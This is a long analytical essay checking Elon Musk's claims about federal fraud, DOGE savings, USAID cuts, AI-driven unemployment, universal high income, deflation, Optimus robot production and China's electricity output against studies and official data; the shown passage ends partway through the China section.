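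The United States has reduced its debt ratio without AI before. Debt held by the public fell from about 48% of GDP in 1993 to about 32% in 2001, after Congress raised taxes and limited spending. A booming economy also helped, which supports the argument in *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, 2026) that growth is needed but isn't enough.

"Nothing else will" is more plausible as a prediction about politics. Swagel said that if growth can't solve the problem, the remaining options are revenue and spending, which he called "inherently political choices". Neither party has been eager to make them. This autumn, Trump proposed sending Americans $5,000 each. Sending it to every adult would cost about $1.3 trillion, more than a year's primary deficit.

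### Half a trillion dollars of fraud

Musk said that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, had estimated fraud at "roughly half a trillion dollars". That is the top of the range in GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024), which estimates annual losses of $233 billion to $521 billion, or 3–7% of the money the government committed to spend. Musk also said this fraud occurred during the Biden administration. GAO published the report then, but the data cover fiscal years 2018 to 2022, and Trump was president for most of that time.

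GAO could not count undetected fraud, so it collected data from 12 agencies on proven fraud, cases under investigation and suspicious cases that nobody had pursued. It then made several assumptions about how much undetected fraud there might be for each known case. It ran the calculation many times with different values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and 90% of the results fell within the published range.

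The method is reasonable, but the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and the White House budget office, then under Biden, disagreed with it. The period also includes the pandemic, when the government paid out huge sums quickly. GAO separately estimated that fraudsters took $100–135 billion in unemployment benefits alone. For pandemic business loans, an inspector general put potential fraud at $200 billion, while the agency that made the loans put likely fraud at $36 billion. Those programmes have ended, so cutting them can't save money now, and GAO warns against using its range to predict later years.

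Patel was sceptical and cited an inspector general's report that, he said, had found about $70 billion of Social Security fraud over seven years. But the report, SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Preventing, Detecting, and Recovering Improper Payments* (2024), is about improper payments, which include honest mistakes and underpayments. NTD gives the figure as $71.8 billion, or 0.84% of the benefits paid from fiscal 2015 to 2022, an average of about $9 billion a year over eight years.

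Patel then asked where the other $490 billion was. That comparison doesn't work, because GAO's range covers fraud across the whole government, while the Social Security figure covers improper payments in one programme. Even with the same scope, subtracting improper payments from fraud wouldn't work. Auditors looking for improper payments check whether the right documents are present, so they can miss a competent fraudster whose documents look right.

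### Twenty million very old people

Musk said that Social Security had 20 million people marked as alive who were over 115 and "definitely dead". He was right that the records were bad. The Social Security inspector general's 2023 audit, *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information*, found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death. But that figure covers everyone who would have been 100 or older, while Musk was describing people over 115. About 13.3 million of them had birth dates in 1906 or earlier, which would have made them older than the oldest known living person.

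The auditors found that only about 44,000 people on the list were being paid. The Census Bureau estimated at the time that 86,000 people aged 100 or older lived in the country, so most of the 44,000 were probably alive and entitled to their pensions. An earlier audit in 2015 looked at people listed as 112 or older. Of these 6.5 million people, only 266 were receiving benefits, and all but 13 of the 266 had the wrong birth date on file, according to HeraldNet's *Comment*.

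Musk told Patel that the main fraud was a "bank shot". Other agencies check Social Security's records to see whether an applicant is alive, so a fraudster could use a dead person's number to get money elsewhere. The inspector general also saw a risk, warning that deaths missing from the records make it harder for the whole government to prevent fraud. Over five years, employers and individuals reported $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older. One number appeared on 405 wage reports. These figures measure reported income, not stolen benefits.

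Social Security had known about the problem since at least 2015. It estimated that marking these people as presumed dead would cost $5.5 million to $9.7 million, and decided the benefit was too small. That decision looks like a mistake, and DOGE deserves some credit for getting the agency to act. In May 2025, DOGE said the agency had marked as dead 12.3 million people listed as 120 or older.

When Patel asked how much money the bank shot cost, Musk gave GAO's figure for all fraud. The largest losses of this kind that DOGE had publicised were much smaller. DOGE said that in 2020 and 2021 the Small Business Administration lent $333 million to borrowers listed as over 115 and $312 million to borrowers listed as 11 or younger. Even if all those loans were fraudulent, they add up to about 0.1% of half a trillion dollars.

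### Payment codes and the 10% argument

Musk said that one simple change DOGE made to the Treasury's main payment system, which sends out about $5 trillion a year, "probably will save $100-200 billion a year". DOGE required agencies to enter a code linking each payment to the money Congress had approved. Agencies had often left that field blank.

The rule is sensible because auditors can't easily trace a payment with no code, and the Pentagon has failed every full audit since its first in 2018, partly because of poor records. But a payment without a code isn't necessarily fraudulent, and an agency can fill in the code and send the same money. The rule would save $100–200 billion only if agencies stopped payments worth 2–4% of all the money passing through the system because they couldn't name a valid code. Musk didn't say how many such payments there were.

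His last argument was that a government with no fraud is impossible, and that even 90% efficiency would be generous. With federal spending at $7.5 trillion, he concluded that waste and fraud must come to at least $750 billion. But the existence of some fraud doesn't show that it exceeds 10% of spending. He assumed the 90% figure, and assuming 99% instead would give $75 billion by the same reasoning.

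The figure also looks too high for a large part of the budget. Interest and Social Security cost about $2.7 trillion, and nearly all of that goes to bondholders and pensioners under fixed rules. If about 99% of that spending is correct, waste and fraud would have to be around 15% of everything else to reach $750 billion. Waste could be that high if it includes programmes Musk considers pointless, but then the number measures his opinion of government policy.

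Musk made a better argument from his time at PayPal. He said that keeping fraud down to 1% of payments there took great effort, and he expects a less careful organisation to do worse. GAO's 3–7% range suggests he is right. But recovering all of it would not solve the debt, because that range equals 0.7–1.6% of today's GDP, between a quarter and just over half of the primary deficit.

### What DOGE saved

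Musk suggested before the 2024 election that he could cut $2 trillion from federal spending. He later lowered the target to $1 trillion, and by April 2025 he was talking about $150 billion. DOGE's website eventually claimed about $215 billion in savings. In November 2025, the head of the government's personnel office said DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation.

In August 2025, Politico checked $32.7 billion of the savings that DOGE had listed for cancelled contracts and could confirm only about $1.4 billion. DOGE had often counted the most the government could have spent under a contract, rather than what it was likely to spend. That December, The New York Times checked the 40 largest claims and found only 12 that seemed accurate. The two largest claims, totalling $7.9 billion, were for defence contracts that were still running.

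Some savings were real. Federal employment fell by about 271,000, or 9%, between January and November 2025. At $150,000 per person in pay and benefits, that would save about $40 billion a year, if the government doesn't hire contractors to do the same work. Congress also cancelled $9 billion of approved spending, mostly foreign aid. But the cuts included about a quarter of the staff at the Internal Revenue Service, so it will probably collect less tax.

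Total spending still rose by $301 billion, or 4%, in fiscal 2025 (Fox Business' *CBO reports $1.8 trillion federal deficit*), and by another 6% in fiscal 2026. DOGE's supporters can reply that it would otherwise have risen more, and the figures in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) give them some support. In the first nine months of the year, spending on Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, interest and defence rose by $297 billion, while total spending rose by only $178 billion, so spending on everything else must have fallen by $119 billion. But $55 billion of that fall was at the Department of Education, mainly because officials had lowered their estimate of what student loans would cost. Spending kept growing on the programmes where Musk said most of the fraud was, such as Medicare and Social Security.

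Musk said he wanted to buy time, so the savings can be measured in days of debt growth. The total debt grew by $2.43 trillion in the year to 27 November 2026, or $6.7 billion a day. If DOGE really saved the full $215 billion it claimed, it delayed that growth by 32 days. The payroll savings delay it by about six days a year.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Musk should never have used his political influence to hunt for fraud, even sincerely, because doing so was unlikely to change much. The debt figures support Mowshowitz's view. Patel made a similar point when he asked why Musk hadn't targeted solar tariffs and permits, which Musk says are holding back AI. Musk replied, "I'm not the president," though he wasn't the president when he cut foreign aid either.

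### The aid cuts

Musk told Patel that fraudsters invent sympathetic stories ("You're killing baby pandas") when the government stops paying them. Mowshowitz objects that this treats everyone who complained about the cuts as a fraudster. He also objects that Musk never mentioned PEPFAR, the American programme that pays for HIV treatment and prevention abroad. The interviewers didn't ask about it.

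In February 2025, Musk boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". USAID, the main American aid agency, had spent around $40 billion in 2023, less than 1% of the federal budget. The following month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes. Musk wrote that nobody had died because of what he called a brief pause in aid.

There is evidence that people did. Save the Children reported that at least five children and three adults with cholera died in South Sudan while walking for hours in extreme heat to find treatment, after American cuts closed clinics closer to their homes. The US government burned about 500 tons of emergency biscuits that expired in a Dubai warehouse after the officials who would normally have sent them out lost the authority to do so. UNAIDS, the United Nations agency for HIV, estimated that by October 2025 about 2.5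 million people had lost access to drugs that prevent HIV infection because of donor cuts, the largest of which were American.

Estimates of the total number of deaths come from models. A 2025 study in *The Lancet* used the past relationship between USAID funding and death rates in 133 countries to project more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including those of 4.5 million children under five. The projection depends on the cuts lasting and on neither other donors nor the countries themselves replacing the money, so the true figure could be much lower, though even a twentieth of it would be 700,000 deaths.

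## Mass unemployment, universal high income and falling prices

Musk told Patel and Collison that companies made up purely of AI and robots will "vastly outperform any corporations that have people in the loop", and that this will happen very quickly. A few minutes later he said Tesla would keep hiring. He has explained what people without jobs would live on mostly in other interviews and posts, between November 2025 and September 2026, where he promises everyone a "universal high income" and expects prices to fall.

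### One human cell in a spreadsheet

Musk's case for AI-only companies is an analogy with spreadsheets. Skyscrapers full of people once did calculations by hand, he says, and a laptop with a spreadsheet now does more than all of them. The spreadsheet would be worse if people still calculated some of its cells. On the Moonshots podcast a month earlier, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post, he said a single manual cell would be the most annoying one in the sheet.

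He is right about speed when the human step is slow and everything else has to wait for it. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten hours of work and AI does nine of them 100 times faster. The claim then takes about 65 minutes if a person still does the last hour of work, and six minutes if AI does that too. However fast the AI becomes, a company that keeps the person can process the claim at most ten times faster than before.

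But a spreadsheet cell is a special case, because a computer does arithmetic better than a person in every way. A person who checks claims may be worth the delay. If one claim in 1,000 contains a mistake costing $100,000, and a reviewer catches half of these mistakes, the review saves an average of $50 per claim. If the review costs $30 per claim, the company should keep the reviewer. Once the AI makes half as many mistakes, the review saves only $25 per claim, and the company should drop it.

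Human work can also become more valuable when everything around it gets cheap. Electronic spreadsheets are an example, which doesn't support Musk's argument. NPR's *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerks since 1980 but gained about 600,000 accountants. Calculation became so cheap that clients wanted far more analysis, which only people could provide.

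Musk's best reply is that the spreadsheet couldn't do the accountant's job, while xAI's digital human emulator is meant to do it. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled this disagreement in 2024. In their model, wages can keep rising forever if there are always harder tasks that machines can't yet do. If machines can eventually do everything people can, wages collapse, because no employer pays a person more than a machine costs for the same work.

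Tesla's hiring plans fit the early part of that story. Musk guessed that the third version of Optimus might do 10–20% of the human work in a Tesla factory, and said output would grow faster than headcount. If each worker produced three times as much and Tesla made four times as many cars and robots, it would need a third more people. Hiring can't keep growing if he is also right about AI-only companies, because a competitor with no staff would eventually undercut Tesla.

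### What has happened to jobs so far

Musk said on Moonshots in January that AI could already do half or more of white-collar jobs, and that only inertia kept people in them. If he is right, inertia is still keeping most of those people employed. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey from July and August in which about 3% of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Three times as many credited AI with a promotion. The 3% is fewer than 40 people, workers don't always know why they were laid off, and the survey can't count jobs that employers never advertised.

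Payroll records are better at detecting missing jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces tasks instead of helping with them, and they remained when the researchers left out technology firms. According to Quasa's *AI's 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026), the researchers put the gap at about 19% in their August 2026 revision, but called the pattern descriptive and found no widespread loss of jobs.

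The pattern is clear among software developers. An earlier version of the study found that employment of developers aged 22–25 fell nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably explain some of the drop.

In call centres, AI has both helped staff and replaced them. Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues found that an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company began hiring people again.

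The best evidence on what companies do after adopting AI comes from Denmark. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) matched a survey of firms' technology to monthly records of every wage payment. It compared each firm with its own earlier trend, then compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that hadn't adopted it. Employment at the adopters was 6% lower after two years and 11% lower by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which hired fewer people but didn't lay off more. Total Danish employment hardly changed, because these firms employ so few people.

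A hiring slowdown should hurt new graduates most, but American unemployment figures don't show this yet. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one didn't change the result. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, since a graduate who can't get a programming job may take a different one.

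The studies disagree about pay. The Danish and ADP studies found that employers adjusted hiring rather than wages. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), which covers 321 American occupations, found weaker real wage growth where people use AI most and no detectable effect on employment. Its measure of AI use comes from conversations with Claude, and occupational averages can hide what happens to the youngest workers, so the payroll evidence on employment seems stronger.

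None of this looks like mass unemployment. But these studies mostly measure companies that gave AI tools to human staff, so they are weak evidence about AI that can do a whole job. In Denmark the effect nearly doubled between the second year and late 2025, so today's figures partly reflect decisions made with much weaker models. If Musk is right, experienced workers should start to fare worse too, and companies with almost no employees should start taking customers from other companies.

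### Three versions of universal high income

Musk has described universal high income in at least three ways. On a podcast in January, his "best guess" was that people would become richer because prices would drop. He also said he didn't have it "all figured out", and predicted social unrest as well as prosperity.

In a post on 17 April, Musk called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" and said AI would produce so much that the cheques wouldn't cause inflation (The Washington Times, 2026). In June he proposed payments directly from the Treasury, according to Mullick's *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (2026).

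The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that in July Musk also thought large-scale redistribution might be needed and was fine with paying "trillions in tax", though he expected money to be meaningless within ten years. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was still promising universal high income at the White House in September, but only as the most likely outcome.

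Musk hasn't said how much a universal high income would be. The table is based on 267 million American adults, GDP of $33 trillion and federal revenue of $5.5 trillion. The amount in the middle row is close to what a typical full-time worker earns.

| Yearly payment per adult | Total cost | Share of GDP | Compared with federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 0.6 times |
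| $60,000 | $16 trillion | 49% | 2.9 times |
| $100,000 | $26.7 trillion | 81% | 4.9 times |

A high income for everyone is impossible in today's economy, but Musk is talking about a much larger one. After ten years of 10% real growth, GDP would be about $86 trillion in today's prices, and paying every adult $60,000 would cost 19% of it. Adding that to present federal, state and local taxes would bring the total to around 45% of GDP, about what Denmark collects now. But the payment might not feel high by then, because GDP per adult would be $320,000. A payment that grew in line with the economy would still cost half of GDP.

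Printing the money would raise far less. Musk's condition for avoiding inflation is that the money supply grows more slowly than output. Americans hold about $23 trillion in cash, bank deposits and similar accounts. If output grew 10%, the government could add at most $2.3 trillion in the first year, or $8,600 per adult, and only if banks created no new money by lending. To print $60,000 for every adult, output would have to grow about 70% a year.

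So a high income would have to come mostly from taxes, and if few people worked, those taxes would have to fall mostly on whoever owned the machines. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of corporate shares. The United States generally taxes gains on shares only when the owner sells them, so Musk could become much richer without owing the trillions he says he would pay. Congress would have to tax profits or wealth more heavily, or give the public a stake in the companies. Alaska does something similar with its oil fund, which usually pays each resident a dividend of $1,000 to $2,000 a year.

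The investor Vinod Khosla, who is about as optimistic about the technology as Musk, thinks politics could make the plan fail. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, quotes his reply that money will be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

### What cash trials can tell

Trials of regular payments mostly test whether people stop working. In the largest recent American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The first results, in 2024, showed that the larger payment reduced the share of people working or looking for work by about 2 percentage points, and reduced working time by a little over an hour a week. In a German trial, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years and worked about as much as a comparison group.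 Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time.

Those results answer an old objection to basic income, but the objection matters less if Musk is right, because nobody would need people to work. Marinescu shares Musk's vision of full automation but doubts his timeline, according to Fortune (2026). A trial that pays a few thousand people also can't show what happens to prices and taxes when everyone gets the money.

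A trial in Kenya came closer. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households, a total equal to about 15% of the local economy, and prices rose by only about 0.1%. This supports Musk's claim that cheques needn't cause inflation if businesses can produce more. When America sent out payments during the pandemic, though, supply couldn't keep up, and economists at the San Francisco Fed estimated that government support had added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021.

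### Whether prices would fall

Musk made his deflation argument most fully on a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath on 30 November 2025. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that prices depend simply on the ratio of goods and services to the money supply. He guessed that output would start growing faster than money in about three years, or around late 2028. With inflation at about 4% in fiscal 2026, that still looks a long way off.

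The ratio leaves out how often people spend each dollar. Economists write the full relationship as:

money × number of times each dollar is spent in a year = prices × output

If the money supply grows 5%, output grows 10% and people spend money at the same rate as before, prices fall, as Musk says, by about 4.5%. But the rate of spending can change. After 2008, the Federal Reserve created trillions of dollars that mostly sat in banks, and inflation stayed low.

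The main objection is that governments and central banks influence how much money there is. The Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation, and if prices began to fall it would cut interest rates and buy bonds. Musk partly concedes this. He told the Moonshots hosts that governments would try to increase the money supply faster but wouldn't manage to spend quickly enough. Japan's long struggle to raise prices shows that a central bank can have trouble doing this alone. A government that sends everyone cheques, as Musk recommends, would find it much easier. Fortune (2025) found that commentators generally expected AI to slow price rises, not to make prices fall.

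Some things would stay scarce even if most goods became cheap. Musk has said everyone could have a penthouse, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. Robots could build everyone a luxurious flat, but not everyone could live on the top floor or in the middle of Manhattan. If most other things became nearly free, people would have more money left to bid for the best locations.

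He also advised listeners not to save for retirement, saying it won't matter in 10 or 20 years. That is bad advice even for someone who thinks he is probably right. If he is wrong, people who didn't save will be poor in old age, which is much worse than giving up a little comfort now to save money they turn out not to need.

### Why deflation makes the debt harder to shrink

Musk agreed with Kamath that deflation would probably bring interest rates down to zero and make the debt a smaller problem. Falling prices by themselves make the debt a bigger problem, because the government owes a fixed number of dollars and each dollar becomes harder to earn.

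If real output grows by 10% and prices fall by 5%, nominal output grows by 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 − 1). With debt at 100% of GDP, an average interest rate of 3.4% and a primary deficit of 2.5% of GDP, the debt equation gives a ratio of 101.4% a year later. With 2% inflation, the same real growth would lower the ratio by more than 5 points. The debt ratio could therefore rise even if the economy grew faster than America's has in any peacetime year since the Second World War.

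The argument could still hold if interest rates fell. The ratio would stay constant if the average rate on the debt fell to 1.9%, and would drop to 98.2% if that rate fell to zero. But the average falls only as old bonds mature, and heavy borrowing by AI companies could keep rates on new bonds high.

Restraining spending would help too. If spending other than interest grew by 2% a year while revenue grew with the economy at 4.5%, the primary deficit would disappear in five or six years. A universal high income would instead greatly increase spending. If the Treasury printed money to pay for it, the debt wouldn't grow, but prices would be much less likely to fall.

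## Optimus and robots that build robots

Musk's forecasts of double-digit growth and falling prices depend largely on robots. In Patel's transcript, Musk calls Optimus "the infinite money glitch" and gives two reasons. He says a robot's usefulness is roughly the product of three exponentially growing things: digital intelligence, the capability of AI chips, and electromechanical dexterity. He also says robots can then build more robots, which makes the growth a "recursive multiplicative exponential".

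Multiplying three exponentials gives a faster exponential. If AI and chips each doubled every year and dexterity doubled every two years, usefulness would grow 5.7-fold a year. But Musk partly double-counts, since better chips are one reason AI improves, and nobody has a measure of dexterity that could show whether it is growing exponentially. Usefulness is also low if any one factor is low, so a highly intelligent robot whose fingers keep breaking is of little use. And in most jobs a robot's usefulness levels off, because a robot with a thousand times the intelligence can't carry boxes a thousand times faster. After that, growth has to come from more robots.

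### Land, copper and other limits

Collison objected that production needs more than labour, so an economy full of robots could still run short of land or copper. Musk conceded the point ("So no, not infinite") but said the economy could grow by many orders of magnitude ("Like a million").

A standard formula shows how much the objection matters. If labour accounts for 60% of production, and every quantity starts at 1:

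output = labour^0.6 × other inputs^0.4

With the other inputs fixed, a thousand times as much labour gives 1,000^0.6, or about 63, times the output. Holding those inputs fixed understates the gain, because robots could also build machines, buildings and mines. The formula also assumes that producers can fairly easily use extra labour in place of scarce materials, which overstates the gain. The table varies both assumptions.

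| How easily inputs replace each other | 1,000 times the labour, all else fixed | 1,000 times everything except land and ore (5% of production) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily, as in the formula | 63 times the output | 708 times |
| Half as easily | 2.5 times | 20 times |
| Not at all | No increase | No increase |

No entry in the table comes near a million, but the limits matter much less at the start. The United States has about 160 million workers, each working around 1,800 hours a year. If a robot were as capable and as fast as a worker, it could do the work of four of them by running 20 hours a day. A million such robots would add 2.5% to American labour and about 1.5% to output. Ten million would add about 14% to output in either of the table's first two rows. Musk could get his double-digit growth for a few years before reaching Collison's limits, provided Tesla made ten million robots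 a year that could do almost any job.

### How much of the work robots must do

Suppose making a robot, including all its parts, takes 500 hours of human work. A robot as good as a person, working 20 hours a day, could do that much work in 25 days. If factories and materials kept up, 10,000 robots could become a billion in about 14 months, which is the "supernova" Musk has in mind.

Musk guessed that version 3 of Optimus might do 10–20% of the human work in a Tesla factory. With the same number of people, the factory could then make 11–25% more, but growth would stop there until Tesla hired more people or improved the robots. Robots that did 90% of the work would allow ten times the output, and 99% would allow a hundred times. Musk told Patel that "You can close that recursive loop pretty quickly", but a loop that still needs people for most of the work is ordinary automation. The share of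 the labour in building Optimus that Optimus does itself would show how close Tesla is to closing the loop.

### The hand

Musk named three hard problems: the hand, real-world intelligence and manufacturing at scale. He said the hand is mechanically harder than everything else combined. Tesla had to design its own actuators (the motors and gears that move the joints), electronics and sensors, because no supplier made them. He said Optimus's hand could already move in all the ways a human hand can.

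Making that hand last has been harder. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays The Information's September report of fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at volume. A month later, a Tesla engineer told investors that the hand was among the hardest parts and that the custom gears still raised reliability concerns, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Musk explained that fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects but survive constant wear, and that they can't heal like skin.

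He also said Tesla has to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month. Musk has talked of a price of $20,000 to $30,000 at high volume. At $25,000, a robot that wears out after a month of 20-hour days costs about $42 an hour, more than most American factory workers earn. If it lasts three years at the same hours, it costs about $1.14 an hour, plus electricity and repairs.

*Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that Musk expects the weakest point in the supply chain to set the pace of production. If each part had a one-in-10,000 chance of being faulty, only 37% of robots would have no faulty parts.

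### Learning without ten million cars

Musk says the AI in Tesla's cars applies very well to robots because both turn video into movement. A Tesla takes in 1.5 gigabytes of video a second and turns it into 2 kilobytes of commands, so the software has to ignore leaves and notice road signs.

Patel pointed out that a robot has dozens of joints to control, while a car mainly steers, speeds up and slows down. Tesla also learned from millions of hours of human driving, and it can't sell robots that don't work just to collect data. Musk agreed that this was "an important limitation". His answer is an "Optimus Academy", where at least 10,000 and perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 robots would practise tasks by trial and error. Millions of simulated robots would also practise, and the real ones would reveal errors in the simulation. By October the plan was for 10,000 to 20,000 real robots.

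That would be a lot of data for robotics. Twenty thousand robots practising 20 hours a day would produce 400,000 hours of experience daily. Physical Intelligence trained π0, a well-known 2024 robot model, on about 10,000 hours in total. But ten million cars driving an hour a day would produce 25 times as much as the Academy, and their drivers already know how to drive, whereas much of the Academy's data would show robots failing. Someone or something would also have to judge each attempt and put the objects back.

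Published research supports parts of the plan:

- **Simulation.** In 2025, Toru Lin and colleagues trained a humanoid's hands entirely in simulation and then tested them on a real robot. It succeeded about 62% of the time at picking up an object and moving it to a target, 80% at lifting a box, and 53% at passing an object from one hand to the other. Simulated contact between fingers and objects is still not accurate enough.
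- **Human video.** Researchers at Nvidia and several universities reported in 2026 that training first on more than 20,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint raised the average success rate of a dexterous robot hand by 54%.
- **Practice.** Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley let robot arms practise jobs such as inserting computer memory, with a person correcting them. After one to two and a half hours, the robots succeeded every time on nearly all the tasks. Robots that only imitated people succeeded about half the time.

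Practice looks like the most promising approach, which favours Musk's Academy. But Luo's robots learned one task at a time, and Musk needs a robot that can do work it hasn't practised. These results also come from laboratories, where failures do little harm. On a production line with one operation a minute, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time needs help every 100 minutes on average. If each rescue takes five minutes, one person can look after at most 20 such robots, or two if they succeed only 90% of the time.

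Collison noted that self-driving cars took about ten years to get from impressive demonstrations to a real service, and that nobody had yet shown an impressive robot hand. Musk replied that much of the work on cars carries over to robots. He was more cautious on a later earnings call (transcript published by AllMind), where he said that the impressive robot videos online show pre-programmed or remotely controlled machines. He said no humanoid could yet do generalised tasks, but he expected Optimus to be the first.

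Musk also said that Grok would organise the robots and assign them tasks. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes a first step towards combining the two, a system called Groktimus that joins Grok to Tesla's vision software. Groktimus played a computer game in a live demonstration at the start of December. Playing a game tests whether the software can see and react quickly, but not whether a robot's hand can grip a cable.

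### From hundreds a week to 20,000

Musk told Patel that production follows an S-curve, which starts "agonizingly slow", accelerates, and then levels off. He expected a long, slow start for Optimus because almost every part is new. He thought version 3 could reach about a million robots a year, and that Tesla would want version 4 before going to ten million.

Tesla ended production of its Model S and Model X cars in May and turned their space in Fremont, California, over to Optimus production. According to Lambert's account of The Information's report, output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that by October Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line for making a million robots a year.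 Musk said reaching that rate, about 20,000 a week, would take "a year, maybe longer".

Going from 500 a week to 20,000 in a year would mean doubling output about every ten weeks. Tesla has increased production faster than that before. It made 260 Model 3 cars in the third quarter of 2017 and about 5,000 in the last week of June 2018. It reached that rate six months later than Musk had promised, though, and could buy many of the car's parts from established suppliers.

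Tesla is building a separate Austin plant for Optimus version 4, with a target of ten million robots a year, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the building's main steel frame was mostly finished by September.

The robots do little productive work so far. Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories do preset tasks under supervision in controlled areas, and the version 3 robots now coming off the line aren't the version Tesla plans to sell. In October Musk promised a video "within a month or two" of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance, so the video is due by about 21 December. The number of hours Optimus works between human interventions would be more useful than a video.

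In March 2025 Musk told Tesla's staff that he hoped to make about 5,000 robots that year and around 50,000 in 2026. Later that year he delayed the start of the production line, aiming to have it running by the end of 2026, according to LongPort, a broker's news service. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) gives the line's planned capacity. The table compares these and Musk's other targets with what had happened by early December 2026.

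| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 robots in 2025 | Missed: Tesla was still making only a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026 |
| 50,000 robots in 2026 | Almost certainly missed: even 1,000 a week since the start of August would give about 22,000 |
| Production starting before the end of 2026 | Met |
| A line for a million a year by the end of 2026 | Mostly installed, but running at a few percent of that rate in August |
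| Deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 | Moved to around the end of 2027 |
| AI5 chip in production around the second quarter of 2027 | Still the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) |

These dates matter a lot to Tesla. Fortune reported in January that Musk wants Optimus to provide 80% of the company's value. 易 reports that Tesla's third-quarter net profit fell 43% from a year earlier while research spending rose 69%, and that Tesla disclosed no sales revenue from Optimus.

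At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He didn't say how many robots that meant (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026), and Tesla's report still gives no production capacity for the robot. A fair test would be whether Tesla is making 5,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, a quarter of the line's planned rate, with some of them doing unsupervised work for paying customers.

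## Whether China wins without a breakthrough in robotics

Late in their discussion of manufacturing, Patel summarized Musk's view as being that China would dominate AI, electric vehicles and humanoid robots without "some sort of humanoid recursive miracle". In Patel's transcript, Musk replies, "In the absence of breakthrough innovations in the US, China will utterly dominate."

Musk gave no date and didn't define domination. American companies produce breakthroughs of some kind every year, so he could always say that his condition, the absence of a breakthrough, hadn't been met. Collison took the main breakthrough to be robotics, which makes the claim clearer. Musk's supporting figures are easier to check.

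### Three times America's electricity

Musk predicted that China's electricity output would exceed three times America's in 2026, but it won't. China generated 10,575 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The United States generated 4,425 TWh, so the ratio was 2.4.

The ratio has hardly changed since. 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), a release from China's energy regulator, reports that electricity use rose 3.7% in the first ten months of the year. If China's output grows at the same rate, it will reach about 10,970 TWh in 2026. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 4,539 TWh for the United States, which again gives a ratio of 2.4. For the ratio to reach three this year, China's output would have had to grow by 29%. At this year's growth rates, the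 ratio would reach three in the mid-2040s. If China grew by 5% a year and the United States by the 1.2% forecast for 2027, it would reach three in about 2032.

Musk may have been thinking of power plant capacity. China has about three times as much, but nearly half of it is wind and solar, which on average produce much less than their rated output.

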